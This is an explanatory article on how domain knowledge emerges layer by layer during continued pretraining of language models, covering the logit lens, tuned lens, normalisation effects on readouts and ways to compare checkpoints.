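# How domain knowledge appears layer by layer when a language model is further pretrained

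## Further pretraining on domain text, and how a transformer forms a prediction

Domain-adaptive pretraining means continuing a pretrained language model's original training on text from one field, such as medicine or computer science. Afterwards, the model predicts text from that field better and usually does better on tasks in the field. Finding out what changed inside the model is harder. One approach is to decode its internal vectors at every layer, instead of only at the last one, to see how deep in the network the field's words and facts become predictable. Researchers can also repeat this on copies of the model saved during training to see how the pattern changes.

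### From a prompt to a prediction

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most common English words are a single token, but other text breaks into smaller pieces. In the textbook's example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, 12 words become 27 tokens. Specialist terms often split in the same way, which makes it harder to track a single word through a network.

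Pretraining works like a guessing game with corrections. The model receives running text and produces, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. Suppose the text runs "So long and thanks for all". At the fifth position the correct answer is "all", and the loss there is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to "all". The loss for a stretch of $T$ tokens is the average:

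$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its computations) to reduce this loss. No one has to label the text, because the correct answers are already in it.

The network that makes the prediction is nearly always a transformer, a stack of layers with the same structure. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give 12 to 96 layers as a common range. The prompt "So long and thanks for" enters as five tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and must also encode its position in some way. Each of the five positions then has its own vector, which every layer updates.

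A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, which the textbook calls the feedforward layer). At the position of "for", attention compares the current vector with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to add up transformed versions of those vectors. Only attention moves information between positions. This matters because "for" alone is weak evidence about what comes next, while "thanks for" and "so long" narrow it down considerably. The MLP is a small two-step network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

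Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each one reads the vector and adds its output back. Write $h^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, which is the hidden state, and write $a^{(\ell)}$ and $m^{(\ell)}$ for what attention and the MLP contribute in that layer. Then

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h^{(L)} = x + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}\right)$$

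where $x$ is the input vector and $L$ the number of layers. The name for this running sum is the residual stream. The contributions add up, but they are not independent. What layer 20 adds depends on everything that layers 1 to 19 put into the stream, so a change to the weights of layer 3 can alter the output of layer 20 even if layer 20's own weights stay exactly as they were.

According to Jurafsky and Martin, the stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the following token in the highest ones, because the training objective applies at the very end. At the fifth position of the example, the early hidden states mostly represent "for" and the late ones mostly represent the token that should follow it.

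To get a prediction, the model takes the last hidden state at the last position, rescales it in a step called the final normalisation, and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding. The result is one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits $u_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* works this through for the same prompt with a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four would not change them, and a word whose logit rises can still become less probable if other words' logits rise more.

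Every hidden state has the same number of coordinates as the final one, so you can pass the hidden state from layer 20, say, through the unembedding and get a full set of scores. Intermediate-layer readouts do this, although training never directly optimized the scores at those layers.

### The same training on a new corpus

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) named domain-adaptive pretraining in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. Others had already continued training language models on text from a single field, but those models had first been pretrained on smaller and less varied text. Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the extra step still helped a model with broad training. They started with RoBERTa, which had been pretrained on more than 160 GB of text, and trained it further on four corpora for 12,500 steps each, or roughly one pass through the data. They then fine-tuned the resulting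 models on classification tasks from each field. To check whether any gains came simply from training on more text, they also ran each task on a copy of RoBERTa adapted to an unrelated field.

The table shows the loss on held-out text from each field before and after further pretraining, and the F1 score (out of 100) on one of each field's two tasks.

| Field | New text (tokens) | Loss before | Loss after | Task score, base model | Adapted to this field | Adapted to an unrelated field |
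|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 7.55 billion | 1.32 | 0.99 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Computer science papers | 8.10 billion | 1.63 | 1.34 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| News | 6.66 billion | 1.08 | 1.16 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.11 billion | 2.10 | 1.93 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |

The gains are clearest for the two kinds of scientific paper, whose vocabulary overlaps least with RoBERTa's original training text. That text already included news, and the loss on news rose slightly. The news task score improved, but this is weak evidence of a real gain because the test set had only 65 articles and scores varied by about 6 points between runs. In the control, adapting the model to the wrong field generally left it worse than no adaptation, so the benefit comes from the content of the new text and not just from more training.

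RoBERTa was trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides, whereas the models in most current work are trained to predict the next token from the text before it. For today's models, domain-adaptive pretraining now means continued next-token training on a smaller, focused corpus. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) uses the term this way for a rather narrow industrial field. The training objective stays the same, and *Large Language Models* describes the process as continuing to train as though the new data had been at the end of the old. Continual pretraining is the wider term, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) applies it to new languages and time periods as well as new domains.

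The practice is now routine, sometimes at very large scale. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built a coding model from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, by continuing its pretraining on mostly code and then applying reinforcement learning. Loss on Cursor's internal codebase fell steadily during the continued pretraining. To test whether lower loss helped later on, the team applied the same recipe to a smaller Qwen model at three levels of compute, and found that lower loss went with higher reward after reinforcement learning. Three points are few, but they are some evidence that better prediction of domain text carries over to later training. Smaller organisations can buy the procedure as a service. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) describes one, announced in December of that year, that lets AWS customers start from early checkpoints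 of Amazon's Nova models and mix in their own data.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Researchers can save any number of checkpoints during a run on domain text, from the unmodified base model to the final version. Because the objective and architecture stay the same throughout, anything researchers can measure on one checkpoint they can measure on all of them.

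### What to measure

The most direct measure is the probability of the correct token, which the training objective acts on. But it is not very informative when the correct token is far from being the top prediction. A medical term's probability might rise from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand, and both values would look like zero on a plot with a linear scale.

Target rank deals with this by sorting the whole vocabulary by score and recording the position of the correct token, with 1 as the best. In the four-word example, if the text had continued with "your", the target rank would be 3. If further training raised the logit of "your" from 0.1 to 1.0 and left the others alone, its probability would double to 0.30 and its rank would improve to 2. Rank shows movement far down the list that is hard to see in the probability, but it doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores.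 When a term spans several tokens, researchers also have to choose which one to use as the target.

Perplexity summarises a model's loss over a whole text as $e^{\mathcal{L}}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss per token, computed with natural logarithms. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing evenly among ten tokens. Because perplexity depends on how the text is split into tokens, it is unreliable for comparing models with different tokenizers. Comparing checkpoints from one run avoids this problem as long as the tokenizer stays fixed.

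Forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier knowledge after further training on other text, and its severity depends heavily on the new corpus. AWS, which sells a remedy, warned that companies that train only on their own data "often encounter catastrophic forgetting". The remedy is to keep general text in the training data, and independent work gives it some support. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) compared mixed data with a complete switch to specialised data, for code and for mathematics. Models trained on the mixture performed better in the domain and kept more of their performance on general text, though they were tiny, at 70 and 160 million parameters. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys a range of larger studies and concludes that mixing in 5–15% of earlier data consistently preserves general abilities, though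 the best share varies. Such mixing is also typical of mid-training, which *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as a stage between pretraining and post-training that strengthens chosen skills, such as mathematics, while maintaining general ones. The border between mid-training and domain-adaptive pretraining is blurry.

A model can forget many facts while its average accuracy barely changes. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of six open models on web pages collected after each model's original cutoff date, then compared answers question by question. On true/false questions about events before the cutoff, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, but 8.2% of its answers went from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. Some of the newly wrong answers will be changed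 guesses rather than lost facts, since guessing gets half of all true/false questions right. Average scores on thirteen general tasks stayed within 0.01 of the base model's for all six models, probably in part because most of the web addresses in the corpus had appeared in earlier crawls, so the training partly repeated old material. A corpus of radiology reports, for example, would offer much less of that protection against forgetting.

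Chen and colleagues describe a "stability gap" in continual pretraining, in which performance drops early in the run and then recovers. Comparing only the base model with the final one would miss this drop.

### Two meanings of "when"

The point at which a model comes to predict a domain term can mean a layer or a training step. Within a single forward pass (one run of the network on one prompt), the weights are fixed, and the term may rise towards the top of the scores at layer 12 or only at layer 30. During training, the weights change, and successive checkpoints given the same prompt may start to produce the term after 1,000 steps or after 10,000. The two meanings are easy to confuse because "early" and "late" are used for both.

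The grid below shows the two separately. Its numbers are invented and represent the target rank of one medical term after one prompt, in an imaginary model with 32 layers.

| | Base model | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 9,000 | 9,200 | 8,700 |
| Layer 20 | 2,400 | 700 | 90 |
| Layer 32 (last) | 40 | 9 | 2 |

Each column follows one prediction through the network, and each row follows one layer through training. Ordinary evaluation fills in only the bottom row. For instance, *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) plots target ranks and perplexity against training step as GPT-2 XL, an older open model, adapts to papers on artificial intelligence. Filling in the rows above requires a readout from the intermediate layers, and most of the difficulty is in deciding how to compute it and how to interpret its values.

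In the middle row, the term scores much higher at layer 20 after further training. Medical knowledge newly stored at layer 20 could explain this, but so could several other things. The change might lie in an earlier layer, whose output the residual stream carries upward. The term might be so common in the new corpus that its score has risen after almost any prompt. The hidden state might hardly have changed, since training also adjusts the unembedding unless the researcher freezes it, and the same vector can then decode differently at two checkpoints. Or the base model might already have carried the information at layer 20 in a form that the unembedding did not pick up, in which case training changed only the format. Even a real gain at layer 20 might not affect the output, because any of the twelve later layers can cancel it.

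## Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer, and why normalisation matters

The logit lens is the simplest way to read a prediction from an intermediate layer. It takes that layer's hidden state and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding, which the model normally applies only to the last layer's hidden state. It needs no extra training, but both steps have trained weights, which domain-adaptive pretraining usually changes along with the rest of the model.

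### Cutting the sum short

Write $W_U$ for the unembedding and Norm for the final normalisation. The last hidden state equals the hidden state after any layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add, so the model's logits $u$ are

$$u = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\big(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

This is exact. The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$u^{(\ell)} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

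The derivation follows *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). At the last layer, there are no later layers to drop, so the readout equals the model's own logits. If they differ in an implementation, the code has a mistake.

For an earlier layer, the readout is the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing transformer, describes this as zero ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zeros. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement. If the later layers add nearly the same vector for every prompt, the unembedding was trained with that vector present, and removing it gives the unembedding an unusual input. Belrose and colleagues raise this objection, and their tuned lens corrects for it by training a linear map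 and offset for each layer.

The method comes from nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers, as the model processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers often decoded to nonsense, and later ones to words of roughly the right kind. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually among the top-ranked candidates. After "GPT-3, an aut", some intermediate layers decoded to "oreceptor", while the final prediction was "oregressive". A reader later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, had described essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

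Another test in the post shows that the readout at one position can miss information the network holds at another. The text repeated a phrase about people saying "plasma", and the model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time. At the position of that prediction, the word ranked first only in the very last layers. But at the position of its first occurrence, it remained unusually visible through the layers, so the network had kept it available all along. *PatchLens* (2026) also warns of the opposite error, since later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

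The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work, because a network could make the same predictions while storing its intermediate results in a different coordinate system at each layer, and the unembedding would then turn them into gibberish. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why this mostly doesn't happen. Each layer adds to the stream, so the coordinates stay the same unless training pushes them to change. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons are plausible, but they describe a tendency that some models follow much less closely than GPT-2.

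The derivation also requires the residual stream to be a plain sum. In most current models it is, because each attention or MLP block normalises its own copy of the stream and leaves the original unchanged (pre-norm). Post-norm models such as BERT normalise the stream itself after every addition, so dropping the later updates also requires deciding what to do with the later normalisations. The chess network is also post-norm, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* kept the normalisations while zeroing the block outputs and the later offsets. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes open models that normalise each block's output before adding it to the stream, so the stream is still a sum and the usual formula applies.

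### What normalisation does to the scores

LayerNorm, the version that GPT-2 uses, comes from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. For a hidden state $h$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + b, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} h_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}(h_j-\mu)^2}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. There are four operations here. Mean subtraction takes the average of the coordinates away from each of them. Rescaling divides by the standard deviation, which gives every vector the same length. The gain $g$ then multiplies each coordinate by its own trained number, and the offset $b$ adds another trained number to each.

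Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper version without the mean subtraction:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} h_j^2}$$

RMSNorm has no offset either. Apart from the offset, it gives the same result as LayerNorm when the coordinates average zero. Most open-weight models released since 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026). Implementations of both add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. This constant is safe to ignore, since *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that its effect is less than one part in a billion for the hidden states of the models it studied.

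**Rescaling.** Dividing every coordinate of the hidden state by the same positive number divides every logit by that number. The tokens keep their ranking, but their probabilities can change greatly. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Multiplying those logits by ten raises the first probability above 0.9999, while dividing them by ten gives 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

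Hidden states usually get longer with depth because each layer adds something to the stream. Suppose the state after layer 30 points in the same direction as the state after layer 10 but is ten times as long. Without normalisation, the top token's probability could go from 0.665 to over 0.9999, and a plot would show a sharp rise in confidence even though only the vector's length had changed. With normalisation, the two readouts are identical. The same distortion can appear between checkpoints if further training makes the hidden states at some layer longer or shorter. Target rank avoids this distortion, which is one reason to report it.

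However, normalisation scales a short early state to the same length as any other, even though later updates might outweigh it in the real forward pass. The normalised probability at layer 10 therefore shows what the model would predict if it stopped there, but not how much of the final answer is already settled by that layer.

After rescaling, all the vectors lie on a sphere, and RMSNorm's gain stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. Stretching changes a vector's direction, so the gain can change how tokens rank. Suppose the hidden state is $h = (3, 2, 1)$, token A has the unembedding vector $(1, 0, 0)$ and token B has $(0, 1, -0.5)$. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so $h$ standardises to $(1.22, 0, -1.22)$. A scores 1.22 and B scores 0.61. A gain of $(0.5, 1, 2)$ reverses the order, giving A a score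 of 0.61 and B a score of 1.22.

| Operation applied to (3, 2, 1) | Resulting vector | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2, 1) | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| LayerNorm, gain (1, 1, 1) | (1.22, 0, −1.22) | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| LayerNorm, gain (0.5, 1, 2) | (0.61, 0, −2.45) | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| RMSNorm, gain (1, 1, 1) | (1.39, 0.93, 0.46) | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| RMSNorm, gain (0.5, 1, 2) | (0.69, 0.93, 0.93) | 0.69 | 0.46 |

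We can also fold the gain into the unembedding. Using the gain $(0.5, 1, 2)$ is the same as giving A the vector $(0.5, 0, 0)$ and B the vector $(0, 1, -1)$. A readout that leaves out the gain therefore uses different word vectors from the model's.

**Mean subtraction.** The last row of the table has the same gain as the third and differs only in using RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. A ranks first again, so mean subtraction can also change ranks. It subtracts a multiple of $(1, 1, 1)$ from the hidden state, which changes tokens' scores by different amounts when their vectors (with the gain folded in) have different sums.

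The offset adds a fixed amount to each token's score. This amount is the same for every prompt and layer but differs between tokens, so it can also reorder them. Rescaling is therefore guaranteed to preserve ranks only if the model has no offset. If you skip the rescaling but keep the offset, the offset has little effect on the ranking when the hidden state has a large norm and dominates it when the norm is small.

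The gain and offset don't adapt to the input. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, suspected that this encourages overfitting, and found that models without them did just as well on six of eight datasets. The final gain causes a problem for the logit lens because it was trained only on hidden states from the last layer. If a coordinate is usually very large there, training may give it a small gain. The logit lens then shrinks that coordinate at layer 10 too, where it may have had an ordinary size.

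An experiment in *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) gives some idea of how much a real model depends on its gains. It converted Orion, which uses LayerNorm, to the Llama architecture, which uses RMSNorm, and compared the outputs before and after by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ that is zero when they match. The divergence was 4.03 with the old gains copied over and 38.72 with random gains. Training just the gains for 100 steps reduced the first figure to 0.27 but the second only to 35.28. These numbers involve every normalisation in the network, so they overstate what a wrong final gain alone would do to a readout, but they suggest that the gain matters.

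Published logit lenses differ in which operations they include, so two papers that report logit lens ranks may have computed different quantities. nostalgebraist read the states after mean subtraction and rescaling but before the gain and offset. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025), a toolkit for the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, applies the whole final normalisation. The formula in *LLM Microscope* (2025) multiplies the hidden state directly by the unembedding, though this may be shorthand for code that normalises first. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) checks whether the vector has already been normalised and, if it hasn't, applies the "corresponding" normalisation, which could mean the layer's own rather than the final one. The check is sensible because some software libraries return the last hidden state already normalised, and normalising it again would apply the gain twice.

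A more drastic solution is to remove normalisation from the model. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 until they ran without it, with a loss 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model's. In such a model, a purely linear step turns hidden states into logits, so the readout no longer has the problems of length and rescaling. However, the fine-tuning produces a new model, so the approach is poorly suited to comparing existing checkpoints.

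### One embedding matrix or two

GPT-2 has "tied" embeddings, meaning that it uses the same matrix for input and output. The network receives a token's vector when the token occurs in the prompt, and uses the same vector to score that token as a possible next token. *interpreting GPT* therefore describes the readout as multiplication by the transposed input matrix. One reader objected that a popular software version of GPT-2 contains a separate output matrix, and nostalgebraist replied by pointing to the line in OpenAI's original code that reuses the input matrix.

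Many later models have untied embeddings, meaning separate input and output matrices. The networks in *Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* (2026), for example, have 32 pre-norm layers, a final RMSNorm and an untied output matrix. In such a model, a token's input vector identifies the token to the first layer, while its output vector is the direction in which a hidden state must point for that token to score highly as the next one. Training does not force these two vectors to match.

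Projecting onto the input matrix is therefore correct for GPT-2 but can fail badly on other models. The failure is easy to overlook because both matrices have the same shape, so code written for GPT-2 may run on an untied model without error. It may even return real words, perhaps ones related to the prompt, since the input matrix is good at picking out tokens that have just occurred. Comparing the last layer's readout with the model's actual logits catches this mistake too.

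Tying also affects how further training changes a readout. In an untied model, each training step adjusts the output vectors of the entire vocabulary, because the softmax compares the scores of all tokens. The step raises the scores of the tokens that came next and lowers the rest. The loss adjusts input vectors only for tokens that occur in the text. In a tied model, both kinds of update apply to one matrix, so a change in how hidden states decode into words also changes what enters the first layer.

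### Comparing the same layer at two checkpoints

Suppose further training changed only the gain in the example above, from $(1, 1, 1)$ to $(0.5, 1, 2)$. The hidden state is still $(3, 2, 1)$, but with LayerNorm, token B moves from rank 2 to rank 1. If B were a medical term, the layer would appear to have learned medical knowledge. A change in the unembedding alone could create the same false impression.

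A simple check is to save the hidden states of the base and adapted models for the same prompts, then decode both sets with each model's readout (its final normalisation and unembedding). The table applies this check to the imaginary model from the previous section, in which a medical term moved from rank 2,400 to rank 90 at layer 20. Ordinary logit lens plots would contain only the first and last rows, which are the same in all three cases.

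| Hidden states | Readout | Case 1: readout changed | Case 2: states changed | Case 3: both changed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Adapted | Base | 2,200 | 110 | 3,100 |
| Base | Adapted | 100 | 2,300 | 2,800 |
| Adapted | Adapted | 90 | 90 | 90 |

In case 1, the base model's states decode to the term through the adapted readout almost as well as the adapted states do, so very little changed inside layers 1 to 20. In case 2, the adapted states contain information that even the old readout can decode, which is much better evidence that the network's processing changed. In case 3, the states and the readout changed together, and neither works well with the old version of the other, so the improvement can't be credited to either one alone.

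For a numerical split, it's better to use the term's logit minus the average logit than its rank, because ranks don't add up. Let $s_{10}$ be that score for adapted states with the base readout, and so on, with the states first. Then

$$s_{11} - s_{00} = \underbrace{(s_{10} - s_{00})}_{\text{states}} + \underbrace{(s_{11} - s_{10})}_{\text{readout}}$$

You could also change the readout first and the states second, which would generally give different values for the two parts. Reporting both orders shows how much the order matters. You can also swap the gain and the unembedding separately. Swapping is harder when the adapted model has extra tokens for domain terms, because the base readout has no vectors for them.

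The check can't show which layer's weights caused a change in the states, or whether the term now scores higher after every prompt. Testing the second possibility would require checking the term's score after unrelated prompts too.

Some training methods avoid half of the problem by leaving the readout unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights, usually doesn't change the final normalisation or the unembedding. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) used the logit lens to compare LoRA-trained Qwen2.5 models with their base models after reinforcement learning on mathematics. It measured the share of the top 25 decoded tokens that differed from the base model's, by checkpoint and by layer. In runs that trained only a selected subset of the LoRA parameters, most of those parameters were in the lower layers, but the decoded tokens changed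 most in the later layers. So even with a fixed readout, a change can appear in a layer far from the weights that caused it.

### How far the readout's own weights move

Case 1 is more of a concern the more training changes the final normalisation and the unembedding. The best-known evidence on normalisation is from BERT. ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024), in *LayerNorm*, fine-tuned BERT-large on eight language-understanding tasks and measured the average absolute change per parameter in each component. For most tasks, the LayerNorm at the output of a layer changed the most. Training only the LayerNorms, about 0.015% of the model's parameters, came close to full fine-tuning (93.1% against 93.4% on a sentiment test, and 74.0% against 76.5% on a logical entailment test). Training the same number of randomly chosen parameters gave 60.7% on the entailment test.

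This shows that small adjustments to normalisation can have large effects. It is weaker evidence that normalisation parameters change the most, because gain values tend to be far larger than individual matrix weights, so the same percentage change contributes more to an average of absolute changes. BERT is also a post-norm model, and its task was classification.

Newer work on next-token models suggests that the gain vectors change much less. In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning or training on long worked solutions. They measured the cosine similarity between the gain vectors before and after training, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Nearly all the values were 1, though the vectors' lengths varied somewhat, and they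 conclude that training scales each gain vector uniformly rather than adjusting individual coordinates. If this also held for the final gain, the change in that gain would alter an RMSNorm model's probabilities but not its token ranks.

That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. Gains start at 1, and raising or lowering each coordinate of a vector of ones by 10% still leaves its cosine similarity with the original at 0.995. Small changes can also be lost when a checkpoint is saved, because the base and instruction-tuned models in the comparison were in a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008. The comparison also covered the normalisations inside the layers, and the final normalisation may behave differently.

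*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) uses a cruder measure, the share of values that changed at all in Qwen3-14B after supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. That share was 55% for normalisation and 97–98% for the other components. But the normalisation figure is 55.23% for all three trained versions, which is odd given how differently they were trained, so it may reflect how the models were stored or compared more than what they learned.

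The unembedding seems to be the greater concern. He and Cao found that post-training changed it more than the matrices inside the layers, which they attribute to its direct exposure to the training signal. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence to domain-adaptive pretraining. It reports continued pretraining of Qwen2.5-3B on 200,000 Tibetan texts. Perplexity on Tibetan fell from 2.98 to 1.61, and the largest weight changes were in the input embeddings and the output matrix, followed by MLP weights in layers 21 to 23. However, the paper measures change by the overall length of the difference between old and new weights, which tends to be greater for larger matrices, and the embedding matrices are the largest in the model. The released Qwen2.5-3B also has tied embeddings, meaning the input and output share one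 matrix, so the two largest changes may be one change counted twice. A new language is also an extreme case, since nearly all of the model's output has to move to a different part of the vocabulary.

The size of a weight change alone is a poor guide to its effect. In *Not How Many, But Which*, training random subsets of parameters changed the weights about as much as training the selected ones, but barely changed the decoded tokens. None of these studies isolates the final gain during domain-adaptive pretraining. Anyone with the checkpoints can quickly inspect it, though, because it has only a few thousand values even in a large model.

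## Tests of whether the readouts can be trusted

A readout can misrepresent a layer even when every normalisation step is correct. Researchers have tested readouts by comparing them with the model's real output, and by altering hidden states to see whether the output changes as the readout predicts.

### Where the logit lens fails

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers. An extended version, designed to work better on GPT-Neo by also passing each hidden state through the model's last layer, had the same problem. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token (the one the model had just read) in more than half the layers. On medical text, this second failure would make medical words in the prompt decode to themselves, so a count of medical words per layer could be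 high even if the model wasn't predicting any.

The logit lens can also be biased, giving some tokens too much probability whatever the prompt. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging the probability that each layer's readout gave to every token over a large sample of text, and comparing these averages with those of the model's real output. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them was 4 to 5 bits. This means, roughly, that the readout's average probability for a token the model often predicts was 16 to 32 times too low. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models from the same family, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

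Suppose the readout at layer 12 gives "tumour" too low a score after every prompt. The word will then rank badly even where the context makes it obvious. If further training reduces this bias, the word's rank will improve even though the model has learned nothing about tumours. That improvement would look the same as learning in a test on one set of medical prompts, so the test also needs unrelated prompts.

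### The tuned lens

According to Belrose and colleagues, the failures occur partly because the logit lens leaves out the vector that later layers add on average. They also found that the format of hidden states drifts with depth. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with extremely large variation appear at layer 4, and even without them, the correlations between coordinates change steadily from layer to layer.

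The tuned lens corrects for both. It gives each layer a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $c_\ell$, which convert the hidden state before the usual readout:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h^{(\ell)}) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + c_\ell\big)$$

The model's own weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $c_\ell$, so as to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q_\ell$:

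$$\min_{A_\ell,\,c_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, right or wrong, because a lens trained on the actual next words could learn facts that the model doesn't have. $A_\ell$ starts as the identity matrix and $c_\ell$ as zero, so the lens begins as an ordinary logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The resulting readouts had much lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens's.

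A lens can predict well while relying on different information from the model, so Belrose and colleagues also ran two causal tests. In Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal changed the lens's output most. They then removed each direction from the model's hidden state at layer 18 and ran the remaining layers. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also had a larger effect on the model's (rank correlation 0.89), and none had a large effect on the lens's output but a small one on the model's. In the other test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from unrelated text and checked whether the lens's prediction and the model's changed in the same way. Agreement was highest in the later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

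### Skipping to the answer

A lens trained to match the model's output can use hints in an early hidden state to predict the answer before the model has computed it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested for this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one prompt, the model reached the answer "red" through the intermediate step "Mars". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but uninterpretable fragments below 58% of the network's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

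In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect. Removing the lens's offset made its readouts there nearly identical to the logit lens's. The tuned lens's better predictions at those layers therefore came from the offset, a vector that is the same for every prompt.

A tuned lens's offsets can be especially misleading when comparing domain-adapted models. If you train a new lens for a medical model on medical text, its offsets can encode which words that model predicts most often. "Patient" might then rank high at layer 2 after any prompt, and a plot would appear to show medical knowledge moving to the start of the network. Decoding without the offset, or with the offset from the base model's lens, would reveal this error.

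Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens as an alternative. It measures how a small change in a hidden state would change the last layer's states, at that position and later ones, and averages the effect over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad u^{(\ell)} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(J_\ell h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

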